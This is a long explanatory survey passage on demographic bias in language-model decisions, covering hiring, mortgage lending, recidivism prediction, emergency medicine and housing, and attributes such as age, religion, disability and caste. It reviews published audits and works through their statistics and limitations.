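- Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models in Japanese, on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Women's names scored 0.16 points higher out of 10. The difference was clear in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. The résumés were conversions of existing ones from JobFair, so the careers in them may not be typically Japanese.
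- *FAIRE* (2025) found racial differences in all five of its models, but the favoured group varied with the model and the profession, and between scoring and ranking.
- Roy and colleagues compared ten combinations of ethnicity and gender in four open models. Three models showed no significant differences. The fourth, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, accounted for all 29, and gave the same orthopaedic surgeon a median score of 78 with a Hispanic man's name and 85 with a South Asian woman's. In a separate test, surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes had no overall effect.

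Some of these differences may have little to do with the group, because having any name on a résumé can change the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without them. When a name was included, one Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate for a fraud-related job a lower score, and one Claude model gave two stronger candidates higher scores, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or White.

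Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, whether to hire a candidate and, separately, what to pay. The models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini recommended paying women less on average. The pay gap was largest in Mistral, at under 3 cents on the dollar, though it reached 11 cents in consulting under one version of the prompt.

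Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, also found that women and Black people usually did worse when a user asked GPT-4 for a number, such as an opening salary offer or a price to bid for someone's bicycle. Black women's names got the worst results overall. Most of the differences disappeared when the prompt included a relevant figure, such as the candidate's previous salary. A screening audit can't detect this kind of bias because its prompts don't request an amount.

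### What a two-point gap means for 10,000 applicants

Suppose that 5,000 Black and 5,000 White applicants with equal qualifications apply to employers that all use the same model, and that the model's approval rate is two percentage points higher for applicants with White names. Then 100 fewer Black than White applicants get a call, whatever the overall approval rate. How serious that gap looks depends on how many people the model approves.

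| Share called overall | White applicants called | Black applicants called | Black rate as a share of White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 4,600 | 4,500 | 98% |
| 50% | 2,550 | 2,450 | 96% |
| 10% | 550 | 450 | 82% |
| 5% | 300 | 200 | 67% |

Only the last row fails the four-fifths rule. The top row resembles GPT-3.5, which approved nearly everyone. Its callback rates for the two groups were almost the same, but it rejected Black applicants about 27% more often than White applicants. A real model's gap would probably change as the employer became more selective, so GPT-3.5's two-point gap may not apply to the bottom row.

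The net figure also understates how many people the name affects, because gains and losses offset each other. At the rates in Gao's audit, if all 5,000 Black applicants had applied under White names, the outcome would have changed for about 290 of them with GPT-3.5, with 198 gaining a callback and 92 losing one. With GPT-5.4-mini, which has no clear gap, it would have changed for more applicants, about 369, with 181 gaining a callback and 188 losing one.

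Race may not explain all those changes, because switching names could change the answer even if both names signaled the same race. Pairs of two White names would show how often that happens, but the audit didn't include any. The distinction may matter little to a rejected applicant, since an employer has no good reason to reject someone over a name, whatever it signals.

### Is a preference for a disadvantaged group unfair?

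Gao and colleagues consider a preference for Black names no better than one for White names, because a screener should treat equally qualified applicants the same. Rozado calls this view individual fairness and contrasts it with group fairness, which sometimes permits different treatment to make outcomes more equal.

The case for individual fairness is that an applicant who loses a callback because of race or gender has done nothing to deserve it, and that a poor White applicant gains nothing from the average advantages of White people. US employment law follows this principle. Title VII protects White people and men too, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that they need no stronger evidence than other plaintiffs.

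On the other view, identical résumés can represent unequal ability. If Black applicants had fewer chances to get good jobs and schooling, the same record may have taken them more talent or effort. And if human recruiters still call White applicants more often, as the field experiments found, a model that slightly favours Black applicants might also bring the two groups' overall chances closer together.

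The second argument supports policies designed to correct a particular disadvantage, and the preferences in these models don't closely match such a policy. Their size ranges from zero to several points, depending on the model. In Rozado's hiring study, the preference for women was stronger in professions where women already hold more of the jobs, which is the opposite of what a correction would require. The models that An and colleagues tested mostly put Black men, who face discrimination, at a further disadvantage.

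Salinas and colleagues accept that some differences in treatment may be justifiable, but argue that anyone who introduces them should do so deliberately, after weighing the benefits and drawbacks. An employer that adopts a model without auditing it has not made a deliberate choice about these differences, whichever group the model favours.

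## Do the same attributes matter in lending, criminal justice and medicine?

The attribute that matters most depends on the decision. In mortgage tests, race has a large effect, but researchers detected no effect of sex. In emergency medicine, homelessness, sexual orientation and gender identity change a model's advice more than race does. In predictions of reoffending, the widest gap is between racial groups, but stating a person's race has only a small effect on the prediction.

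### One model on four tasks

In 2023, Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, four prediction tasks with the same prompt design. Two used the COMPAS and German Credit records. The third was to predict whether a student scored above 500 in reading, using data on 3,404 American students who took the international PISA test in 2009. The fourth was to predict whether a patient had heart disease, using data on 303 patients examined for it. Each prompt included four solved examples.

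| | Attribute | Right answers | Group gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Decisions that change when the attribute is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Race | 66% | 31.5 points | 28.1 points | 5.4% |
| Reading score | Sex | 66% | 1.6 points | 5.3 points | 5.8% |
| Credit risk | Sex | 54% | 3.1 points | 6.1 points | 1.7% |
| Heart disease | Sex | 75% | 16.7 points | 11.8 points | 5.6% |

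The group gap is much larger for reoffending than for the other tasks, but the swap test gives about the same result for reoffending as for reading and heart disease. The reoffending gap on COMPAS stayed wide regardless of the choice of examples. Across eight versions of the prompt, some with deliberately lopsided examples, it ranged from 26 to 33 points, compared with 0 to 8 for reading and 1 to 13 for credit.

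The small gaps for reading and credit have different explanations. On the reading task, logistic regression had a gap of 34 points and changed its prediction for 21% of students when their sex was changed. American girls read better than boys in 2009, so the classifier presumably learned to count sex in girls' favour. ChatGPT mostly didn't, and it was about as accurate.

On German Credit, by contrast, ChatGPT could barely do the task. Calling everyone a good risk would have been right 70% of the time. The group gap does not show a 25-point difference between men and women in how often the model approved people who were bad risks, although the test included few women who were bad risks. All five decisions that changed in the swap test were about women.

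The heart disease result is even less certain, because the test set had only 89 patients and the 5.6% represents five changed decisions. It also isn't clear that a fair model should ignore sex here. In the full dataset, 55% of the men and 26% of the women have the disease, and Li and colleagues note that sex may be relevant to the diagnosis.

### Why the two measures disagree on COMPAS

The group gap on COMPAS can be split into two parts. Let B be the share of Black defendants whom the model expects to reoffend, B′ the share of the same people after a swap to "white", and W the share of white defendants. Then

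group gap = (B − B′) + (B′ − W)

The first bracket is the effect of the stated race. It can't exceed the share of Black defendants whose prediction changed in the swap test (5.9%). At least 25.6 of the 31.5 points must therefore come from the second bracket, which reflects differences in the rest of the record.

The prompt included the commercial COMPAS risk score, from 1 to 10, which could produce most of that gap by itself. In ProPublica's data, 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants had a score of 5 or more, so a model that copied the score with that cut-off would have a gap of 24 points. The COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race, but it does ask about friends' arrests and crime in the neighbourhood, among other things. A swap test doesn't change the score, so any information about race in the score remains.

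A small flip rate therefore doesn't show that the model is fair. Its gap between the two groups is more than twice the real difference in reoffending (about 12 points in the data Chouldechova analysed), so its error rates must differ between them. The stated race may also matter more in other set-ups. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 no solved examples, deleting race from the COMPAS records narrowed the gap by 18 points.

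Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tested eight models in nine domains, including cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They compared how well the models classified these cases across states and across applicants' genders and ages. Performance differed between groups by an average of 5 to 7 points for the four commercial models and by less than 2 points for three small Llama models. But the Llama models were very poor at the task, scoring 12 to 25 out of 100, while the commercial models scored 46 to 60. As with German Credit, the differences may be small because the models do poorly on every group.

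### Mortgage applications with the race stated

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed attribute-swap test for lending. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining two races with three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). The prompt also gave the applicant's income, debts, loan amount, property value and state. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to approve or reject each version and choose an interest rate.

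The researchers estimated the effect of race with a regression:

y = β₁ × (credit score) + β₂ × (Black) + φ + error

Here y is the model's decision, and φ is a constant for each real application, so β₂ measures how the decision changes when the same application is labeled Black instead of white. For approvals, β₂ was −0.085, so GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than identical white ones. An increase of one standard deviation in the credit score, or 61 points, raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points. Being listed as Black lowered approvals as much as losing about 120 points of credit score (0.085 / 0.043 × 61).

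Interest rates for Black applicants were 0.35 percentage points higher on average. The penalties in both approvals and interest rates grew for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the gap was 13.3 percentage points for approvals and 0.47 for interest rates. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost about $35,700 over 30 years.

All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants. The gap in approvals varied more between models. The two Llama 3 models approved at least 99% of applications, which left almost no room for a racial gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had an approval rate 9.8 percentage points lower for Black applicants. It also gave a usable answer to only 74% of the prompts about them, compared with nearly all the prompts about white applicants. A lender using it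 would have to handle the unanswered applications another way, and a delay or manual review could itself disadvantage Black applicants.

Gender and age mattered less. The difference between men and women was not statistically significant, and GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), also compared each group with applications that stated no race. Being listed as Black lowered approvals by 7.7 points and as Hispanic by 1.2, while white and Asian applicants did slightly better than those with no stated race.

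These effects are large compared with the effect of race on human lenders' decisions. In 2023, US lenders turned down 16.6% of Black applicants for ordinary home purchase loans and 5.8% of white ones, but most of that difference reflects the applicants' finances. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that observable risk factors leave only 1 to 2 percentage points of the gap in denials unexplained, and that some of the remainder reflects risk factors the researchers couldn't observe directly. Human lenders may behave differently when they know the law requires them to report each applicant's race.

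In conference slides, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) compare the models' advice with the outcomes of 1,000 real loans. Without the borrower's race, the model suggested nearly the same interest rates for Black and white borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and loan sizes. With race included, its rates for Black borrowers were 0.43 percentage points higher. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often, which suggests that the higher rates don't reflect risk missed by the other loan details. However, the comparison of late payments has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way and covers only people whose loans a lender had approved.

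### The neighbourhood as a proxy for race

A lender can leave race out of a prompt, but a mortgage application still has to identify the property. Because American housing is segregated, the address can reveal a lot about the applicant's likely race. In Georgia, Black people make up 92% of the population of Stonecrest and 10% of that of Alpharetta. US lenders have a long history of refusing loans in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, and US credit rules have long forbidden them to reject someone because of the neighbours' race.

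Bowen and colleagues replaced the stated race with the name of a city, using the cities with the largest and smallest Black shares in each state. The approval gap fell to 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but interest rates were still 0.06 points higher in the cities with more Black residents. First names and surnames had a larger effect, with gaps of 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates. A city is often a weak signal of race, since the Black shares of the two cities differed by less than 5 points in 12 states.

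Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger signal in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They collected 8,373 mortgage applications from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas, all from census tracts (areas of a few thousand people) with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each application to a model twice, once with its real tract and once with a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area. Only two lines changed, the tract's income relative to the metropolitan area and its percentage of minority residents.

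The four models tested were small and open, and one was a version of Llama trained further on financial text. The widest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B rejected 54.7% of applications with the real tract and 34.0% with the white one. The table below pools the paper's results across the five states, counting every application equally, and shows how many percentage points more often each model rejected the version with the minority tract.

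| | Black tracts | Hispanic tracts | Asian tracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Llama-Open-Finance 8B | 9.1 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Agarwal and colleagues stress that gaps are larger for Black and Hispanic tracts than for Asian ones. The contrast is clearer if each state counts equally, with gaps of 13, 13 and 10 points for Llama 3.1. But it can't show that the models distinguish between these groups, because the prompt gave only the total minority percentage, not which minority. That percentage was probably lower for Asian tracts, which were defined as at least 30% Asian, while the threshold for the other two groups was 50%. The applicants' finances may also have differed.

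It is also uncertain how much of the gap is a reaction to race, because the comparison does not fully control for tract income. The researchers chose the white tract with the closest income and rejected matches more than 10% apart, but the white tracts could still have been slightly richer on average, and the prompt showed the models the difference. Such small differences seem unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, but small models sometimes react strongly to trivial changes in numbers. Changing only the minority percentage would show how much of the gap is due to race, and comparing two white tracts with slightly different incomes would show how much the stated income matters.

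Two other features of the design may have widened the gaps. Real lenders had turned down all of these applications, so many were probably borderline cases in which a small difference between prompts could change the answer. The prompts also contained no credit score, which left the models with less information about the applicant and perhaps made the neighbourhood more important. Bowen's prompts did include a credit score, and real lenders had approved 92% of the applications in that study.

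### Different reasons for the same rejection

US lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked each model to choose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report to the government. They then compared the model's choices in cases where it had rejected both versions of an application.

Mistral's decisions barely changed with the neighbourhood, so an audit of decisions alone would have found it close to neutral. However, the reasons it gave for rejections did change. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons with the real tract and 2.6 with the white one. It included "other" in 51% of those rejections with the real tract and in 8% with the white one. Applicants can do little about "other", unlike "insufficient cash", which they can address by saving more.

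Some of the models' reasons for rejection had no basis in the application. Llama 3.1 cited collateral for 40% of rejected applications from Hispanic tracts in New York, but for 25% of the same applications when the tract was changed to a white one, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. The financial version of Llama cited credit history more often for Black tracts in Georgia (53% to 46%), although the prompt contained no credit history.

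The models don't seem to have copied this from lenders. Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's reasons with the real lender's, dividing the number of reasons both gave by the number either gave. The average overlap was only 0.21 to 0.40, and in three of the four models it was slightly lower for the minority tract, even though that was the version the lender had assessed. Research on real mortgage denials finds that lenders cite collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants, the opposite of what Llama did. Lenders do give "other" as a reason more often for applicants of colour, as Mistral and Qwen did.

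### Emergency patients

Tests of language models in medicine cover more attributes than tests in lending, including some that rarely appear in bias research. The largest study began as a preprint, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), and *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025. The published version covers nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half synthetic according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. Each case appeared in 32 versions with the same symptoms but a different description of the patient, such as Black, homeless, transgender or high-income.

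A 2026 review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, summarises results in which language models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other groups. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

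The preprint reports more detail from an earlier run with 500 synthetic cases and 23 descriptions. The models answered four questions about each patient, and the researchers compared the answers with those for the same patient without any description.

| Question | Models with significant differences | Examples of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Is a mental health assessment needed? | 9 of 9 | Homeless +73% and transgender men +41% (GPT-4o), bisexual +36% (Qwen2 72B) |
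| Where should treatment take place, from home to intensive care? | 7 of 9 | Homeless +14% (Phi-3.5 mini) |
| Which further tests are needed, from none to a CT or MRI scan? | 4 of 9 | High income +7% (Qwen2 72B) |
| Is the case urgent? | 2 of 9 | Homeless +3% (Gemma 2 9B), Black and Native American +3% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Race had some effect, but a much smaller one than homelessness or sexual orientation. The changes in urgency are weak evidence because 23 descriptions, four questions and nine models give 828 possible comparisons, and about 41 would pass the usual 5% test by chance. Chance can't explain the large differences in mental health recommendations, and the review reports that the published findings held up after a correction for the number of comparisons.

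Because the baseline is a patient with no description, part of an effect could come from mentioning any personal detail. But recommendations for a mental health assessment rose in some cases and fell in others, which is evidence against this being the main explanation. Phi-3.5 mini recommended an assessment about 8% less often for Arab and Asian patients.

It is harder to decide whether such differences are unfair in medicine than in lending. Homeless people have higher rates of mental illness, and a doctor may reasonably keep someone in hospital who has nowhere to recover. But that doesn't justify a psychiatric assessment for nearly every homeless patient, whatever brought them in. Extra care isn't always a benefit either, because unnecessary assessments and invasive procedures take time and carry risks. The fairest benchmark would be each patient's needs, which a swap test doesn't measure.

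*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, and found that sex, ethnicity, income and health insurance were the main sources of bias, while education mattered less often. Qwen rated women as needing less pain medication and more often recommended transferring uninsured patients. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) applied the emergency design to a single complaint, using 100 synthetic cases. It varied both the patient description and the amount of clinical detail, which allows a test of whether models rely more on social labels when they are given less information about symptoms.

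### Housing for homeless people

There is less evidence from public services. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) used the records of 471 homeless people whom a charity's street workers saw at least monthly from 2019 to 2021. There were about four men for every woman. Models predicted the best housing each person would reach by 2021, on a four-level scale from the street to permanent supportive housing.

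In most versions of the test, the models correctly identified the housing level that women actually reached less often than they did for men. Racial differences were smaller. The gap by sex was widest in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had trained further on the charity's records. This model was also the most accurate, with 70% of its answers right, compared with 23% without that training. The researchers suspect that the shortage of women in the training data caused the gap.

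Adding summaries of the street workers' notes reduced the differences between groups. For the trained model, the average distance between a group's recognition rate and the overall rate shrank from 7.1 points to 2.1, but accuracy fell to 69%. The notes were short and heavily redacted, so longer ones might introduce other biases.

When the prompt for a smaller, untrained model emphasised a stronger proxy, the best housing a person had reached before 2019, the model's accuracy rose from 33% to 62%, but the average difference between groups also rose, from 2.8 to 4.2 points. Past housing predicts future housing well partly because people who had trouble getting a place before may face the same obstacles again.

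None of these differences is precise. The researchers set aside 15% of the records for testing, or about 70 people. Roughly 14 of them would be women, divided among four outcomes, so one person can change a recognition rate by many percentage points.

### What explains the differences between domains

A model's fairness in one domain is a poor guide to its fairness in another. In tests by Mekky and colleagues, models with better fairness scores in recruitment generally had worse ones on human rights cases, with a correlation of about −0.9 across the eight models. Much of this correlation comes from the small Llama models, which were unfair in recruitment but too weak at the legal task for their results to differ much between groups. Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for Black names in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, but in Agarwal's study it rejected mortgage applications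 more often in minority neighbourhoods.

Race stands out in criminal justice because prior charges and the COMPAS score, the entries a model has most reason to use, differ between Black and white defendants. That explains why the gap between the groups is wide even though few predictions flip when only race is changed. Men reoffend more often than women, but the COMPAS tests measured only race, so the effects of the two attributes cannot be compared.

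In lending, race matters more than sex, which is the reverse of income prediction. A likely reason is that mortgage applications state the applicant's income. A model that has to guess someone's earnings can use sex as a clue, but sex adds little once the prompt states the income. Race may keep its influence because so much writing about American mortgages discusses race, neighbourhoods and rejected applications together, though this is a guess, because none of these experiments traced the effect back to the training text.

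Homelessness, sexual orientation and gender identity stand out in medicine partly because Omar's team asked about mental health, which medical writing often links to these groups. The same labels had much less effect on whether a case was judged urgent, where symptoms and vital signs leave less room for assumptions. The gap by sex in the housing data most likely arose because the model had few records of women to learn from, so more balanced data could eliminate it.

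## What is known about age, religion, disability and other attributes?

Among the less-studied attributes, the evidence is strongest for age. When ten open models released since 2025 had to choose between two job applicants, all ten favoured younger applicants, and the average gap was larger for age than for race or sex. Two experiments found that models favour applicants with no sign of a disability. The evidence on religion, nationality, caste, sexual orientation and social class is thinner or conflicting.

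### Why sex and race dominate the research

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviews 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published over ten years by four leading organisations and conferences. Gender appears in 80% of the papers, race or ethnicity in 30%, age in 21%, religion in 19% and nationality in 13%. A paper can count towards several attributes, and the counts include work on stereotypes in text as well as decision experiments.

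Much of the imbalance exists because sex and race are easier to test. The standard tests use the Adult records and first names, which both indicate sex and race but don't show whether someone is gay or uses a wheelchair. A name like Mohammed suggests a religion, an ethnic background and perhaps a migrant family, so a test that uses it can't separate their effects.

A dataset can record an attribute but have too few people in one group for a useful comparison. German Credit records whether applicants are foreign workers, but when Van den Bulck and colleagues sampled 100 applicants with adverse predictions, 98 were foreign workers. That share is so odd for a German bank that the labels may be reversed. Each added attribute also multiplies the number of combinations to test. *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2024) covered sexuality but left out nationality, disability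 and immigration status, partly to keep the number of categories manageable.

The imbalance doesn't match what is known about human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly all correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020. The analysis found discrimination against disabled and older applicants at least as severe as ethnic discrimination.

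### Age in 70 kinds of decision

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) was the broadest early test that included age. It examined Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers had a language model propose decisions that someone might hand to an AI system, and kept 70, ranging from small-business loans and work visas to parole, organ transplants and whether to go on a date. Each prompt described a person in a paragraph and ended with a yes-or-no question to which "yes" was the better answer for that person. Combining the 70 decisions with nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five racial groups produced 9,450 prompts.

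The researchers converted p, the rescaled probability of "yes", into log-odds:

y = log(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds prevent strong candidates from hiding a preference. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, but it raises a 95% chance only to 98%. Measured in percentage points, the same preference would look much smaller in the second case. The team then fitted a regression:

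y = Xβ + Zu + ε

Here β contains the average effects of age, gender and race, u contains the variation in those effects between the 70 decisions, and ε is what remains unexplained. The comparison person is a 60-year-old white man, so a positive effect means Claude 2 favoured a group over him.

Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and everyone who wasn't white, and it disfavoured people over 60. The figure of 60 is the average of the nine ages used in the prompts. The regression fits a straight line through those ages, so it shows a decline with age but not where the decline begins. Part of the decline may be defensible, since the questions included military enlistment and the ages went up to 100.

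Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, adapted the test for two newer models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 65 scenarios with stricter templates that change only race, gender and the related grammar. Both models favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women, much as Claude 2 had. But the new version leaves out age, so evidence on age in recent models must come from other tests.

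### Older applicants in hiring

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested age, race and sex together in *Monocultural Biases*. They showed each model a vacancy and two short applicant profiles and asked whom to interview. One profile stayed fixed. The other had eight versions, which varied whether the name suggested a Black or white man or woman and whether the graduation year implied an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. The test covered 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree, with ten pairs of profiles for each. The researchers ran each version 20 times, half with the profile order reversed, for 121,600 prompts per model.

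The table shows the results for the post-trained versions, in percentage points. A minus sign means the first group in the column heading got fewer callbacks.

| | Older and younger | Women and men | Black and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | −13 | 0 | 3 |
| Granite 4 | −10 | 4 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 | −9 | 2 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 | −6 | 2 | 1 |
| Moonlight | −5 | 1 | 5 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | −5 | 10 | 0 |
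| Ernie 4.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Falcon H1 | −2 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| All ten together | −5.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Age has the largest effect in five models and sex in four, while in Moonlight age and race have about equal effects. Age is the only attribute that disadvantages the same group, older people, in every model. If many employers used such models, older applicants could face the same bias wherever they applied. Bone and colleagues found that 20.1% of the older profiles and 14.5% of the younger ones would be chosen less than half the time by at least nine of the ten models.

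Changing an applicant's age is harder to interpret than changing a name, because it also changes how quickly their career seems to have progressed. A senior engineer who graduated eight years ago has risen quickly, while one who graduated 30 years ago with the same title may have stalled. A model could therefore penalise slow progress instead of age itself, although the older applicant loses the interview either way. Forcing a model to choose between two applicants also magnifies small preferences, as Rozado's hiring experiments showed for gender. The models had at most 35 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial systems may behave differently.

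Asking models for their opinions gives the opposite result. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models about the claim that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and about its reverse. Nine leaned towards older workers, though one of those results could be due to chance. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's stated views on age are a poor guide to which candidates it would choose to interview. However, they used different sets of models, so they don't prove that any one model's stated views conflict with its choices.

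### Religion and the reasons models give

Religion ranked first in a study of how models explain decisions. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each scenario stated the decision, such as an employer's rejection of an applicant, and the model only had to explain it. Each scenario had two versions, which differed only in the person's group. Veldanda compared the explanations on eight measures, including length, tone, reading level and the number of distinct reasons.

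Both people in a pair receive the same decision, so a difference between their explanations doesn't affect who gets the job or loan. It can still harm someone who gets one vague sentence instead of three specific reasons, because that person doesn't know what to improve or dispute. But a model may explain unequally and decide equally, or the reverse, so these results can't show whether religion matters more than age in the decisions themselves.

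The mean effect size was 0.82 for religion, 0.71 for race, 0.68 for age and 0.65 for gender. Religion has the least data, with 40 pairs from eight scenarios, compared with 145 pairs for race. The ranking also has a more basic problem. If Δ is the difference between two explanations on one measure, such as word count, the effect size is

d = (mean of |Δ|) / (standard deviation of |Δ|)

An absolute difference is never negative, so d is above zero whenever the two texts differ at all, and they would probably differ if both names were Christian. Suppose that Δ is pure noise and follows a bell curve around zero. Then

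d = √(2/π) / √(1 − 2/π) ≈ 1.32

which is higher than any value in the study. Doubling every difference would also leave d unchanged, because it doubles the numerator and the denominator alike. A d of 0.82 therefore doesn't mean that religion had a larger effect than gender. Pairs of names from the same religion would provide the missing baseline.

The differences are more informative when their direction is included. Explanations for Muslims contained on average 1.55 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, and they contained fewer in 62% of the pairs. They were also 14 words shorter, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Explanations for women were 17 words longer than those for men. Veldanda made 25 comparisons of this kind and found four significant differences, where chance alone would produce about one.

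Some of the extreme cases may be technical accidents. Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Answers had a limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). If the model used most of those tokens on its written reasoning, which Veldanda removed before measuring, few would be left for the explanation.

### Disability and health

Mentioning a disability on a résumé can lower an applicant's ranking, even when it comes with an achievement. Glazko and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare a résumé with a longer version that added a disability-related award and similar items. Keita and colleagues note that these extra honours lowered the ranking, though they should have raised it. GPT-4 ranked the longer version first in only about a quarter of 60 comparisons.

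*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) examines the questions about disability that many application forms include. The candidates had the same gender, race, qualifications and experience, and applied for jobs such as cashier and software developer, in which employment rates differ little between disabled and non-disabled people. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability over those who disclosed one, and also favoured them over candidates who declined to answer. Employers collect these answers to monitor diversity and don't need to pass them to the model that screens applicants.

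Health can also distort a language model's explanation of a decision in which it played no part. In one of the tests by Van den Bulck and colleagues, a conventional algorithm assigned students to remedial classes without using any information about their health, and the prompt to GPT-4o mini stated this. The model still mentioned health in 28% of its explanations for students in poorer health, compared with 2% for those in good health. Nearly half of the mentions described health as a factor in the outcome. When the researchers changed good health to bad in otherwise identical records, the share of explanations that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%.

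### Caste, nationality, sexual orientation and class

Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of caste in their hiring audit. They used India's 2011 caste census to pick surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two officially recognised disadvantaged groups, and compared them with other surnames. Each résumé appeared in 80 versions, half with men's first names and half with women's.

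Individual scores sometimes differed a lot. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé 30 out of 100 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Of these two surnames, only Damor is from the disadvantaged group. But Nemotron 3 Ultra favoured the disadvantaged group when it scored a lawyer 78 as Sneha Yadav and 55 as Sneha Jha. The researchers looked for such cases after the main test, and some large differences will occur by chance among so many scores. Surnames are also an imprecise signal of caste, which could hide a real effect.

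Other studies of caste have had mixed results. Among those Roy and colleagues review, one experiment found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect. Field experiments have found that human employers in India discriminate by caste, which is a good reason to test more models.

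Research on nationality often overlaps with research on ethnicity. *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) told ChatGPT and Llama a person's country and asked for job suggestions, and both models tended to suggest low-paid jobs for Mexican workers. More recently, Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, including Arabs, whom such audits usually leave out. Five models estimated a salary for every version. Men got estimates 1% to 3% higher in every test, but the ethnic differences varied from model to model. The Arab versions also mentioned a language and cultural affiliations, so even a consistent difference could have come from those details.

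The clearest results on sexual orientation come from the medical tests by Omar and colleagues and may not apply to jobs or loans. *Protected group bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* provides weaker evidence because it tested only GPT-3.5 and had a single person label each answer.

Social class is harder to isolate than the other attributes, because its usual signs, such as income and education, are often legitimate reasons for a decision. A fair test would change only a sign of family background, such as a parent's occupation, and keep the applicant's own record the same. In 2024, Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi, in *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, studied a different question, namely which groups models associate with poverty. They used nearly a million sentences such as "In the property market, Asian people are often seen as ...", and calculated

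P(poor) / (P(poor) + P(rich))

from the probabilities of nine words for poverty and nine for wealth. All four models, the newest of which was Llama 2, linked the demographic groups with poverty more than neutral terms such as "people", and linked women with it more than men. The result concerns associations in language, and it leaves open whether a model would treat a poor applicant worse than a rich one with the same qualifications.

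### When attributes combine

A model can treat older and younger people equally on average, and men and women equally on average, and still disadvantage older women. Suppose that 100 people in each of four groups apply for a job, and that a model calls back these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Older | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | |

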